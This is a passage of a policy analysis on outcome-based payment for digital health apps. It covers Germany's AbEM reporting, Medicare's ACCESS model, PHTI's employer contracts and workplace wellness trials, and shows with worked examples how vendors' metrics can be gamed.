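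The manufacturers' case is more detailed. In *Key Points for a Practical Implementation of Accompanying Success Measurement (AbEM)* (2024), SVDGV argued that log-ins, time spent in the app and the rate at which patients complete units do not indicate whether a treatment works. It wanted each manufacturer to choose its own measures. In its 2025 response, SVDGV proposed counting either the weeks in which a patient is active or the modules they complete, along with the number of active days per week. But it defined an active day as one with a log-in, although it had dismissed that kind of measure seven months earlier. Completed modules are a better measure, at least for apps based on cognitive behavioural therapy, because they show that the patient has seen the material.

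SVDGV also wanted patients to count as dropouts only if they press a button or write to the manufacturer to say that they are stopping. The app would then ask whether they had reached their goal, a useful question because it would separate smokers who have quit from patients who gave up. But this definition would miss most of the dropouts that insurers worry about, since people who lose interest in an app seldom bother to tell the manufacturer.

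SVDGV's objection about price is stronger. Approval studies already include patients who used the app little or gave up, and the negotiated price reflects the results of those studies. Cutting the price again for low use would penalise the manufacturer twice for the same patients. This holds as long as people use the app about as much in ordinary care as they did in the trial. If 20% stopped early in the trial and 50% do so in practice, the original price was based on an optimistic figure, and a reduction would be fair. SVDGV adds that the price should also be able to rise when results are good.

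Other companies and associations want AbEM changed or abolished. GAIA's *Änderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung für DiGA* (2025) rejects the planned AbEM and asks for one based on outcomes. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, includes a section in its comments on a later digital health bill about tying the performance-based part of the price only to patient-reported outcomes. eurocom's *Abänderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung bei Digitalen Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2025) calls for abolishing AbEM. VDGH (2026), which represents the diagnostics industry, wants AbEM and the 20% rule removed from the law, partly because voluntary surveys produce skewed data.

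The survey results are skewed, which is a reason to improve the surveys rather than abandon them. Usage data avoid this skew because the app records every user, but a contract that relied on them instead would measure the wrong thing, even if it did so precisely.

Patient representatives took part in a ministry workshop on AbEM in August 2024, together with insurers, care providers, manufacturers and researchers. The ministry says the workshop influenced its draft but does not record what the patient representatives asked for. Patients' interests differ from those of both negotiating parties. A patient with insomnia would like to know which of two apps is more likely to help, and the ministry lists this kind of informed choice among its reasons for publishing the results. SVDGV opposes such comparisons even between apps for the same condition, because the treatments work in different ways.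 Patients still have good reason to want the comparison, and a shared outcome questionnaire would make it fairer. The ordinance has BfArM publish a list of suitable questionnaires, but each manufacturer tells BfArM which one it will use, so two insomnia apps could have scores that are not comparable.

The ministry estimates that the surveys will take patients 35,000 hours a year in total, and it wants the illness-specific questionnaires to have around ten questions so that people will finish them. Some patients cannot take part. SVDGV gives the example of people with aphasia, a language disorder, who may be unable to read or fill in a questionnaire, and it asked for exemptions for apps for such patients. An exemption would spare the manufacturer a meaningless score, but someone else, such as a speech therapist, would then need to assess whether the app helped those patients.

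### Performance pay before the performance data

Until 25 March 2024, German law encouraged performance-based prices but left them optional. The ministry reports that manufacturers and the GKV-Spitzenverband did not agree on a single one under those rules. The new law gave them until 1 January 2026 to agree on such prices, and Covington notes that they have to renegotiate existing agreements that lack a performance component. If the talks fail, the case goes to the arbitration board. When the first term of the board's impartial members ended, the two sides did not fill the seats in time, and pending cases could not proceed.

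The ordinance does not settle how AbEM should affect the price, which the ministry expressly left to the negotiating parties. They could tie payment to minutes of use, use relative to the recommendation, satisfaction, symptom scores or a mixture of these, and they could set the performance-based share above 20%.

The timing also makes a good contract hard to write. The 20% rule took effect more than 15 months before BfArM is due to receive its first usage report and more than two years before the first reports on patients' health. Any performance-based price that the parties agree or the board sets during 2026 must therefore either rely on other data, such as the approval study or the manufacturer's own records, or include a formula to be applied once the AbEM results arrive. With such a formula, the contract must also specify who holds the disputed fifth of the price until then.

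Covington's lawyers, who advise the companies that have to do the reporting, doubt that AbEM will do much to improve the apps or patient care, but they are almost certain that it will have a decisive effect on price negotiations. Their doubts are probably justified for the first year of reporting, because the reports will contain only usage data. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests keeping the payment for use small that year, since a manufacturer cannot yet earn anything for results that nobody measures. The law allows this only if the parties find something better to base the 20% on. They could use the trial results at first and switch to the illness-specific questionnaires when those become available. A contract that starts by paying for minutes of use and sets no date for replacing that measure could go on rewarding app B long after insurers have data showing that its patients still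 can't sleep.

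## Medicare's ACCESS model and payment for measured improvement

Pear Therapeutics sold prescription apps for treating addiction that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Its 12-week trials measured whether patients stayed off drugs and remained in treatment. Too few insurers agreed to cover the apps, and Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Trials that short can show that an app works for the participants, but an insurer also wants to know whether its own members will do as well and whether the benefit will last.

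An insurer can get round this by paying in full only when its own patients improve. Medicare, which covers older Americans and some younger people with disabilities, began testing this idea on 5 July 2026 in a voluntary ten-year programme called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). The buyer is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS chose the measures and targets itself, whereas German insurers and app manufacturers have to negotiate how performance affects the price. The companies that treat the patients take the measurements.

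### What Medicare pays

ACCESS has four clinical tracks, each with a fixed annual payment per patient. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives these rates for the period up to the end of 2027:

| Track | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Established heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as diabetes | $420 | $210 |
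| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 |

CMS calls these sums outcome-aligned payments. They replace the usual Medicare fees for visits and services, so a company can't also bill Medicare for the same patient. Medicare pays 80%, and the patient owes the other 20% unless the company waives that share for everyone.

For a patient with depression, Medicare's share of the $180 is $144. It pays the company $12 a month for the first six months, or $72 in total, and withholds the other $72 until the year is over. The company gets all of the withheld money if at least 50% of its patients met every target that applied to them. If fewer did, Medicare reduces its payment by

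1 − (share of patients who met all their targets ÷ 50%)

If 40% of patients succeed, the company loses 20% of the $144 and receives $115.20. The reduction cannot exceed 50%, so a company keeps the $72 from the first six months even if none of its patients succeed, though CMS may expel it from the programme. The deductions apply only to Medicare's share, so a patient who pays the other $36 owes it whether or not the treatment helped.

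Medicare pays a company with 100 such patients the full $14,400 if it has 50 or more successes, and $7,200 if it has 25 or fewer. Between 25 and 50, each additional success adds $288, twice what Medicare pays for one patient for a year, but successes beyond 50 add nothing.

A second deduction applies when more than 10% of a company's patients start certain services for the same condition with another Medicare provider. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* presents this as a way to avoid paying twice for the same care. If 20% of patients start such services, the company loses about 11%, or $16 per patient on the depression and anxiety track. This deduction cannot exceed 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions.

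### What counts as improvement

CMS measures depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27, and anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-question form scored from 0 to 21. Patients fill in both forms and need at least 10 on one of them to join at the first-year rate. A PHQ-9 score that starts at 10 or more must then drop by at least 5 points, and a GAD-7 score that starts at 10 or more must drop by at least 4. If a patient starts below 10 on either form, the final score on that form only has to be below 10.

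A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 15 therefore meets the target while still quite depressed, and one whose score falls from 10 to 6 misses it. A patient who joins because of anxiety can count as a success if the anxiety eases enough, even if their depression score rises from 3 to 9 over the year.

CMS describes the required change as the smallest clinically meaningful one, not the goal of treatment. Measuring change from each patient's starting point rather than against a single cut-off gives companies less reason to avoid the sickest people.

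At the end of the year, patients also rate how much better or worse they feel overall, on a seven-point scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse", much like the one planned in Germany. The company meets the requirement by submitting the answer, whatever it is. CMS wants these answers partly to check whether a 5-point drop matches a change that patients notice. It had also planned to require a questionnaire on daily functioning, such as self-care and getting along with people, but has made it optional for now.

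On the two heart, kidney and metabolic tracks, patients may have to meet several targets. Someone with high blood pressure, obesity, prediabetes and high cholesterol has to meet four, one for each condition. The blood pressure target is a systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) below 130 or a fall of 15 points. The weight target is a loss of 5% or a body mass index under 30. An obese patient whose pressure falls from 160 to 140 meets the first target, but still counts as a failure if they lose only 3% of their weight and remain obese. If patients had an 80% chance of meeting each of four targets, and the chances were independent, only 41% would meet all four. The company would then lose about 18% of Medicare's payment despite doing fairly well on every measure.

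### Two companies with different patients

Suppose two companies each treat 100 people with depression. Company A's patients score 14 on the PHQ-9 in a random half of weeks and 8 in the other half. The company advertises to people in weeks when their symptoms are worse, so they all join with a score of 14. Its app has no effect on their depression. At the end of the year, about half of them score 8 by chance, a 6-point drop that meets the target.

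Company B enrolls people who have been severely depressed for years. Only 10 of them would have met the target without help, but 35 meet it with Company B's care. In this example, everyone's anxiety score stays below 10 and nobody starts substitute care.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would meet the target anyway | 50 | 10 |
| Patients who meet it in the programme | 50 | 35 |
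| Successes due to the care | 0 | 25 |
| Medicare's payment per patient | $144 | $100.80 |
| Medicare's total payment | $14,400 | $10,080 |

Medicare pays the useless app $4,320 more than the useful service. All of Company A's successes come from regression to the mean, which its choice of patients makes possible. The most profitable patients are those whose symptoms come and go or who have only recently become ill. A low starting score doesn't make a patient more profitable, because the required drop is the same whether the patient starts at 14 or 24.

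A company can't openly restrict itself to such people. It has to treat every condition on its track, needs CMS's approval for any extra medical exclusions, and may remove patients only in limited circumstances. But it can advertise directly to patients, who don't need a referral, and choose where the advertisements appear. *Assessing ACCESS*, an analysis by the health policy consultancy McDermott+, notes that the flat rates do not vary with how ill patients are, so a company is not paid more for taking harder cases.

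The timing rules help Company A even more. CMS originally required a final measurement at the end of the year, even for patients who had reached their targets earlier, to check that the improvement had lasted. The later payment rules let companies on the depression and pain tracks submit final scores up to 180 days early. If a patient then gets worse, CMS still counts the success, although it uses the later scores for monitoring.

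There are reasonable arguments for this rule, since depression often returns and a company that helped someone through six good months has achieved something. But the rule also gives companies several chances to test a patient during a good week. If Company A tests each patient three times, weeks apart, and submits the first score that meets the target, the expected share of successes rises from 50% to 87.5% without any treatment. CMS could prevent this by fixing the date of the final test in advance, or by averaging two scores taken a month apart.

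### Dropouts and crises

ACCESS treats dropouts much more strictly than most vendors' own reports do. Patients who quit or stop responding stay in the total, and a missing final score counts as a failure. In the German survey example, excluding missing answers raised the apparent success rate from 50% to 71%, while counting them as failures under the ACCESS rules would lower it to 25%. CMS set the threshold at 50% partly to allow for patients who lose interest.

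A company has 60 days to submit a patient's first scores, and if it misses that deadline, CMS removes the patient from the programme. A patient who gives up in the second week, before the company has submitted any scores, may therefore never count as a dropout.

People with suicidal thoughts cannot join the depression and anxiety track, and CMS removes patients from the calculation if they become ineligible during the year. Its published rules do not specify whether a patient who becomes suicidal in month five is then ineligible. If so, the company's success rate excludes that patient. If not, the patient counts as a failure unless their scores recover in time. Either way, a suicide attempt costs the company no more than a score that falls by 4 points instead of 5. CMS presumably also removes patients who die, because death ends Medicare coverage.

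The ninth question on the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, but payment depends on the total score. A patient who sleeps and eats better can meet the target even if their answer to that question gets worse.

The deduction for substitute care may also discourage companies from referring patients elsewhere. In the first version of the rules, the list of substitutes for depression care included initial psychotherapy sessions. CMS later replaced these with psychiatric diagnostic evaluations, the appointment a psychiatrist would normally use to assess a patient who is getting worse. The deduction begins only above 10%, so a company with a few such patients would not lose money, but one that takes on severely ill people could exceed that limit by referring them properly.

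CMS relies on other rules to protect patients in these situations. Each company must have a physician as medical director and a written safety plan that covers adverse events. When a patient needs more than the company can offer, it must refer them to a suitable clinician and, if the patient agrees, update their regular doctor within ten days. CMS can expel a company that ignores these rules. But none of them changes the payment formula, so enforcement depends on CMS finding out what happened.

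### Checks on the companies' figures

The companies collect the scores that determine their pay. For blood pressure, CMS requires an average of at least three readings from a validated cuff that transmits the data, and it bans manual entry. No device can measure depression this way, so CMS forbids companies to change the wording, order or answer options of the questionnaires, asks for screenshots of what patients see, and may audit any score. These rules should stop crude manipulation, but it would be hard to detect a friendly coach who reminds patients how far they have come just before they fill in the form.

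CMS also plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for differences between patients. Publishing them could give Company A a reason to help more than half of its patients, but only if the adjustment accounts for how recently they became ill and how much their symptoms fluctuate.

The best safeguard is a randomised control group. In the first year, CMS assigns it about 10% of the people who try to enrol in a track. They keep their normal Medicare benefits but can't join that track for 12 months. Both groups consist of people who tried to enrol, so regression to the mean should affect them equally. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says that the evaluation will look at quality of care and Medicare spending, and that a good result could lead the government to make the programme permanent.

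This comparison has two limits. The companies collect the first questionnaire scores after random assignment, and only from the patients they treat, so CMS will have to survey the control group to compare symptoms. The comparison also doesn't affect what each company earns. Company A receives full payment for reaching 50% even if 50% of its control group also improved.

CMS could instead pay for the difference between the two groups, but the estimate would be imprecise for most companies. With 900 treated patients and 100 controls, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. It seems more practical to pool similar companies and use their control groups to set a separate threshold for each type of patient.

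### The case for paying by outcome

CMS has a strong reason to avoid paying for activity, especially when software does the work. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made the general argument at an event covered in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026): "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity." A nurse can make only so many calls a day, which limits what Medicare can owe for them, but an AI system could call every patient each morning at almost no cost and bill for each call. CMS warns that loosening the time requirements in existing billing codes could raise spending sharply for this reason.

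The second argument is that payment for outcomes frees clinicians to use whatever technology improves health, in person or remotely. Sutton and Shiff (2025), the CMS officials in charge of the model, make this argument in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*. The fast-working insomnia app in the German example would lose nothing under this kind of payment when its patients stopped using it. ACCESS asks companies to stay in touch with patients all year, but it doesn't require any particular kind or amount of contact.

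These are good arguments against paying per call or per minute, but they don't show that the 50% threshold separates good care from luck. Whether it does depends on how CMS wrote the rules, which CMS can fix.

### Companies divided over the rates

The rates were lower than the industry expected, and some of the best-known digital health companies did not join. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that Omada Health and Hinge Health chose not to apply and that Sword Health is not taking part. Omada's president supports payment by outcome but says the rates do not cover the cost of good care. Anh Kremer of Sagent Behavioral Health makes the same complaint about the depression and anxiety track in Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*.

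Some participants defend the low rates. Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of the AI heart-health start-up Empirical Health, told Fierce Healthcare that companies should "stop whining" and deliver care more efficiently. Neil Batlivala of Pair Team, which wants to give every patient an AI care manager, argues that the rates have to be low to encourage the use of AI. Withings, which makes connected health devices, says the rates suit it, but it already has customers and spends little on marketing.

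All of these companies have something to gain from their position. Omada would benefit from higher rates, and a start-up benefits from telling investors that it can work with less. The arithmetic supports Omada's view for any service that relies on people. If a therapist costs $72 an hour, Medicare's $144 a year pays for two hours and leaves nothing for software, marketing or data reporting. A company can survive on that only if software does nearly all the work or many of its patients need very little care.

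In *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, a commentary on ACCESS and three other payment models, the physician Barr (2026) argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many practices can build the data systems to manage it. A small clinic whose patients improve may still lose money because it reports late. Software companies have less trouble with reporting, so the rules may favour them over the doctors who already know the patients.

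### AI companies and the TEMPO pilot

By September 2026, CMS had accepted 160 organisations for the launch. They include Doctronic, which offers an AI doctor, the wearables maker Whoop, and established groups such as Aledade, which helps medical practices manage the overall cost of care. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care clinicians, most of the first 150 or so had never served Medicare patients. Ashul Govil, medical director at the participating company Story Health, thinks the majority have never really delivered care or shown results for patients. He expects ACCESS to succeed only with heavy use of AI and thinks responsible companies should accept early losses while they learn what is safe.

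Some of these companies may use software that the FDA has not yet authorised. The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets selected manufacturers supply a device to ACCESS patients before it has the authorisation it would normally need. The manufacturer first discusses with the FDA how it will limit risks and collect data. Patients must give extra consent, and as part of this they are told that the device is in a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data.

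Pear had authorisation but couldn't get enough insurers to pay, whereas a company in TEMPO can earn Medicare payments first and use the data it gathers to seek authorisation later. This could bring useful products to patients years sooner. It also makes the quality of the ACCESS data more important, because a before-and-after improvement like Company A's could be used to support an FDA application.

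### Expansion before the first results

*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS will add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco in spring 2027. CMS will also extend the payment period for chronic pain. The substance use track will give companies like Pear the kind of payment Pear lacked.

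ACCESS has no full-year results yet because the first patients will not complete their year until July 2027. In late November 2026, CMS was still sending Medicare patients letters to explain the model, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from the community pharmacists' association NCPA. Companies treating depression can submit their first final scores from about 6 January 2027, but those scores will come only from patients in treatment, and the comparison with the control group will take longer. Private insurers that cover 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payment methods. Those that copy the 50% threshold now will do so before anyone knows how many patients would have reached it without the programme.

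## Employers paying for enrolment, use and results in digital health

An American employer that wants to pay for results, as Medicare does under ACCESS, is in a weaker position. CMS could write its own targets and set up a randomised control group. The benefits manager of a mid-sized firm has a yearly budget and a broker's shortlist, and often has nobody on staff who can check a vendor's figures.

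Much of the public information about these deals comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which the Peterson Center on Healthcare founded in 2023 to evaluate digital health products. PHTI surveys buyers, reviews the evidence on products and publishes model contracts, and it accepts no financial contributions.

### From the broker to the invoice

Three-quarters of the employers in PHTI's *2025 State of Digital Health Purchasing* (2025) bought through a broker. PHTI's *Playbook on Performance-Based Contracting* (2026) describes one such purchase. BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer with mostly hourly staff, wanted to make mental healthcare cheaper and easier to get. Its benefits consultant asked vendors to predict how many employees would enrol and how much they would use the service. BJ's checked the predictions against its own medical claims and turned them into contract targets.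 It paid mostly in upfront fees, which was reasonable because its main worry was that staff couldn't get care at all.

The traditional fee is a fixed monthly sum for each member, meaning anyone entitled to use the product. A firm that pays $2 a month for each of its 5,000 employees spends $120,000 a year, or $600 per user if 200 people use the app. The firm could instead pay $50 a month for each "engaged" employee, which would also cost $120,000 a year for 200 users. It would then pay nothing for people who never open the app, but the vendor would gain $600 a year for every extra person it could count as engaged.

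The definition of engagement therefore matters, and it varies widely. Kate McIntosh, a physician at the insurer Health New England, told PHTI about one vendor that counts people as engaged only if they use its app daily at least 80% of the time. She contrasted it with products that count anyone who picks up the phone once.

Many contracts add a refundable performance guarantee, known as a clawback. PHTI found that buyers rarely enforce clawbacks as written, and that shortfalls usually become discounts on future invoices. Suppose 20% of the firm's $120,000 fee in the example above is refundable, and the vendor misses every target. The vendor offers $24,000 off next year's bill, which the firm can collect only by renewing and paying another $96,000. A firm unhappy enough to leave has to fight for the refund or give it up, so the guarantee is worth least to the most dissatisfied buyers.

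An executive at a large national health plan told PHTI, "I've never seen a clawback that wasn't contentious." Employers often can't successfully dispute the numbers. Nathan Counts of Amtrak said that vendors produce most of the savings estimates his company receives, and "there's no way we can validate those claims internally."

As in Germany's planned survey reports, an average can also hide people who get worse. Suppose a vendor guarantees an average drop of 4 points on a depression questionnaire. If 60 of 100 employees improve by 8 points and 40 get worse by 2, the average drop is 4 and the vendor meets its guarantee.

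PHTI recommends withholding the performance payment until someone has validated the results. This removes the refund problem, though the two sides can still argue about what the results were.

### What buyers count, and what would make them leave

PHTI's 2025 survey covered 309 people who buy digital health products for health plans, employers and hospital systems. Of the 148 with performance-based contracts, 86% measured enrolment, 62% used patient-reported outcomes such as symptom scores, and 50% used biomarkers such as blood sugar. Buyers could name several measures, so many of those who measured enrolment also measured health outcomes.

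Only 16 of the 148 respondents were employers, and the rest worked for health plans and hospital systems, so these figures are limited evidence about employers. The previous year's survey is more informative. PHTI reported that employers tended to look at adoption and engagement when judging a contract, while 95% of health plans and 88% of hospital systems focused on health outcomes.

All 114 employers answered a question about which three factors would most likely make them change products, and their answers are a better guide to their priorities in 2025.

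| Reason to change | Employers | Health plans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cost | 74% | 59% |
| User satisfaction or needs | 53% | 33% |
| Difficult relationship with the vendor | 52% | 17% |
| Lack of meaningful engagement | 21% | 26% |
| Poor clinical outcomes | 18% | 43% |
| Data security or privacy concern | 12% | 30% |

An employer limited to three choices might leave out clinical outcomes even though it cares about them, or because it never sees them. Even so, employers cited a difficult vendor almost three times as often as poor clinical results. User satisfaction gives employees some influence, but the ChatGPT experiments found that people can be pleased with something that isn't helping them.

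In the 2026 survey, 68% of employers said they used performance-based contracts, up from 14% a year earlier. *PHTI Survey Reveals Majority of Employers and Health Plans Tie Digital Health* (Pennic, 2026) presents this as part of a shift in how buyers contract. It may be, but the two samples may contain very different firms. PHTI's sample leaned towards larger healthcare companies in 2024, while its employer respondents in 2025 were mostly HR leaders at smaller companies outside healthcare. PHTI did not weight the data to correct for the difference. The survey firm also changed, from NORC in 2025 to KRC Research in 2026.

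A change in the mix of firms surveyed could by itself produce a jump this large. If 10% of small firms and 80% of large ones use such contracts, a sample with 90% small firms averages 17% and a sample with 20% small firms averages 66%, even if no firm changes its practice. The figure for all buyers has swung similarly, from 79% in 2024 to 48% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. It seems unlikely that nearly a third of all buyers abandoned these contracts in one year and that many then came back. Until someone compares the 2025 and 2026 employers by size and industry, the 68% describes only the 115 employers who answered and is not evidence of a trend.

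The 2026 survey suggests that checking results is still hard. Pennic reports that 45% of buyers had difficulty combining vendors' data with their own records.

### A model contract for depression and anxiety apps

PHTI's playbook includes contract templates for buyers without their own lawyers and actuaries. More than 50 people and organisations contributed, including employers, insurers, and vendors such as Headspace and Spring Health. The template for depression and anxiety products ties 40% of the contract's value to engagement, 40% to visits with a therapist or coach, and 20% to improvement in symptoms.

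This share for results is surprisingly small. In the same template, PHTI recommends tying most of a contract's value to performance, and in its diabetes and blood pressure templates the share is 70%. PHTI says this is because buyers of mental health products mainly want to expand access and see engagement as an early sign of improvement.

To count as engaged, an employee must first complete onboarding, an initial assessment or a first visit. They must also fill in a validated questionnaire within 15 days of enrolling. After that, each month they need one live session, two modules of digital cognitive behavioural therapy, or two message exchanges with the care team. PHTI advises that the employee start at least one of these interactions, so that a vendor can't earn its fee just by sending reminders. This is much stricter than counting log-ins, but two short exchanges with a coach still qualify,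 and they may do very little for someone with serious depression.

The symptom measures are the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, the same questionnaires that Medicare uses. The vendor's payment for results is:

payment = maximum payment × (number who improve enough ÷ number engaged for four months)

PHTI lets the two parties decide how many points are "enough". It counts only people who stay engaged for four consecutive months, although it expects symptoms to improve within 6 to 12 weeks. Someone who gives up in week three is therefore not counted, and neither is someone who recovers in week eight and stops. The vendor gets no credit for some successes, but it also isn't marked down for anyone who left because the app wasn't helping.

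The template also has no rule for missing final scores. Suppose the contract is worth up to $100,000, with $20,000 for results. Of 200 employees who start, 100 stay engaged for four months. Seventy of those complete the final questionnaire, and 42 have improved enough.

| Who counts | Success rate | Payment for results |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 people with a final score | 60% | $12,000 |
| All 100 engaged for four months, with missing scores as failures | 42% | $8,400 |
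| All 200 who started, with missing scores as failures | 21% | $4,200 |

Counting missing scores as failures understates the improvement rate, since some of those people will have got better. If all 30 engaged people with missing scores had improved, the rate for the 100 would be 72%. The true figure is between 42% and 72%, and the contract should specify how to count missing scores. Without a rule, the vendor has little reason to follow up with people who are probably doing badly.

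A buyer could shrink the gap by having someone else collect the scores. Pfeiffer describes a study of US veterans that did this in *Outcome-Based Measures of Depression Care Quality*. The veterans' clinics already recorded PHQ-9 scores, but the researchers gathered their own, mostly with automated systems, to avoid bias and to reach patients who had dropped out of care. PHTI's template gives the buyer a right to audit the vendor's data, which can catch false scores, but an audit can't recover scores that nobody collected.

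Regression to the mean could also make a vendor's targets easier to hit. PHTI acknowledges that the effect may be larger for people with more severe symptoms, but its template has no comparison group. These measurement problems affect only the 20% of the payment that depends on results. If nobody's depression improves but employees keep booking sessions and sending messages, the vendor can still collect $80,000.

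### What PHTI found about the products themselves

There is good evidence that some of these products work. PHTI's 2025 assessment drew on more than 5,300 articles and data sources. PHTI's *Virtual Solutions Depression Anxiety Overview for Policymakers* (2025) reports that self-guided apps produce clinically meaningful improvements in depression and anxiety among people who aren't otherwise getting psychotherapy. Fierce Healthcare's *Virtual depression and anxiety programs prove effective but costs vary wildly* reports that all the products PHTI evaluated improved symptoms. Most of the studies were of people with moderate to severe symptoms, so the benefit may be smaller across an employer's whole workforce, where many users have milder problems.

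Some pricing models may nevertheless raise costs for employers and health plans, according to a summary of the assessment on the news aggregator Ground News. An employer might pay a flat fee for 5,000 people when only 200 get treatment, and easier access to therapists means more sessions to pay for.

A product that works benefits an employee with depression even if it costs the employer more, but an employer that mainly wants savings might drop it. This risk adds to the usual fear that buyers will keep a useless product because its enrolment looks good.

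PHTI makes a weaker case for paying so much for engagement than for the products themselves. *Health Technology at an Inflection Point* (2025) says that strong engagement aligns closely with good clinical outcomes in virtual mental health tools. Using the tools more might make people better, or the link might be a selection effect. Employers faced the same problem earlier with wellness programmes.

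### The Illinois workplace wellness trial

Workplace wellness programmes offer health checks, advice and classes, often with cash rewards for taking part. Many early studies compared employees who took part with those who did not and found that participants were healthier and cheaper to insure.

In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) tested a new wellness programme at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. They invited 12,459 employees to take part, and 4,834 completed the first survey. A lottery then gave 3,300 of them access to the programme, and the other 1,534 became the control group. The programme offered a health screening and an online health-risk questionnaire, followed by activities such as classes on managing stress or giving up smoking.

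About 56% of the people with access completed both the screening and the questionnaire. When the researchers varied the reward at random, $100 raised completion from about 47% to 59%, while $200 raised it only to about 63%. A vendor with an enrolment target could have come much closer to it by paying people to take part.

The researchers then compared participants with non-participants within the group that had access, as older studies had done. Participants had lower medical spending and used the campus gym more. An employer looking at those figures would have concluded that the programme worked, and a vendor could have reported them without saying anything false.

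But the programme had attracted healthy people. In the year before it began, the participants already had healthier habits than the people who later declined to take part, and their medical spending was about $1,400 lower.

The lottery allowed a fair comparison, between everyone who was offered the programme and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took part. Because only some of the first group participated, this comparison dilutes any effect. The researchers could correct for that:

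effect per participant = (average with access − average without access) ÷ share who took part

For example, if people with access cost $28 a year less on average and 56% took part, the saving per participant would be $28 ÷ 0.56, or $50. This calculation is valid only if the offer alone has no effect on people who ignore it.

After more than two years, the trial found no significant effect on total medical spending, productivity, self-reported health or most health behaviours. Its confidence intervals also ruled out 84% of the effects on medical spending and absence that earlier studies had reported. The programme did increase health screening and, in the first year, the share of employees who believed that management cared about their health and safety. In a follow-up, Reif, Chan and colleagues (2020) found no significant changes in measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol after two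 years, though more employees said they had a regular doctor.

An employer could still gain financially from such a programme. If it appeals mainly to healthy people, it may persuade more of them to join the firm or stay. Jones and colleagues estimated that raising the share of these cheaper employees by about 4.5 percentage points would cover the programme's whole cost. The employer's spending per head would fall without anybody's health improving. A contract that pays the vendor for savings could then reward it for changing who works at the firm.

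A second trial, at BJ's Wholesale Club, gave similar results in a very different workforce. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) compared 20 randomly chosen worksites that received a programme with 140 that did not. After 18 months, employees at the 20 sites were more likely to report regular exercise (69.8% against 61.9%) and efforts to manage their weight. The two groups did not differ significantly in measured weight, blood pressure or cholesterol, or in medical spending or absence.

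Neither trial shows that a depression app would fail, because both tested general programmes for people who were mostly well, whereas PHTI's evidence concerns treatments for people with symptoms. Comparing users with non-users can still mislead, however, and PHTI's rule of counting only people who stay engaged for four months selects even more strongly than the Illinois comparison did.

Buyers can run such trials themselves. PHTI describes a regional health plan that introduces products to randomly chosen members first and uses the others as a control group. Employers seldom do this because they don't want to exclude anyone. When a vendor can't take everyone at once, a short waiting list with places assigned by lottery would be a fair compromise. Most employers would have too few users for a clear answer, but a broker that sells the same app to fifty firms could combine their data.

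### The dispute over diabetes apps

Engagement looks even less reliable as a proxy in diabetes. A person can log their blood sugar every day for a year without changing their diet or medication, and a vendor would have good reason to call them highly engaged.

In March 2024, PHTI reviewed eight digital diabetes products, including those of Omada, Teladoc and Virta. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Compared with usual care, most products lowered HbA1c by only 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points. PHTI concluded that they raised spending without delivering meaningful clinical benefits. It was more hopeful about Virta's very low-carbohydrate diet programme, though the programme's main study wasn't randomised.

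Companies in the review objected that PHTI had relied on a narrow and dated set of studies and overlooked newer evidence about their products. The complaint is serious because software can change a great deal between a trial and its publication, but it would be more persuasive if the newer studies had good control groups. Suppose HbA1c falls from 8.8% to 8.0% among an app's users and from 8.8% to 8.4% among similar patients without it. The vendor can advertise a drop of 0.8 points, and PHTI can report a benefit of 0.4. Both figures are accurate, but the employer would get only the 0.4-point benefit for its money.

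The vendors' better argument is that a small average effect could hide a large one among people whose diabetes is badly controlled, and employers could offer the product to them alone. PHTI seems to accept some of this, since its diabetes template lets buyers limit a product to people with an HbA1c above 9, people who have just started insulin, or people with a recent emergency visit or hospital stay. But these people are also the most likely to improve without the product, so a comparison group matters more in a contract limited to them than in one covering everyone with diabetes.

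Vendors told PHTI that light early contact can lead to deeper participation later. That may be true, but it is a reason to pay for the later participation or, better still, for blood test results. PHTI's diabetes template ties only 30% of payment to engagement and the rest to a laboratory HbA1c result.

PHTI still holds that use alone isn't enough. *PHTI Assessment Finds Virtual CKD Management Fails to Slow Disease Progression* (Pennic, 2026) reports a similarly negative verdict on virtual programmes for chronic kidney disease. PHTI also plans a new diabetes evaluation for 2027, which will cover newer weight-loss and diabetes drugs and continuous glucose monitors, according to *PHTI Launches New Digital Diabetes Evaluation Centered on GLP-1s and CGMs* (Pennic, 2026). The new evaluation should help settle whether the 2024 verdict was out of date.

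### What employees might want from the contract

PHTI's purchasing surveys covered buyers, not employees. The named contributors to its playbook are also mostly buyers, vendors and consultants. The closest to a workers' representative is 32BJ, a union of building workers with its own health fund. Saying what employees would add to these contracts takes some guesswork, but several omissions are hard to justify from an employee's point of view.

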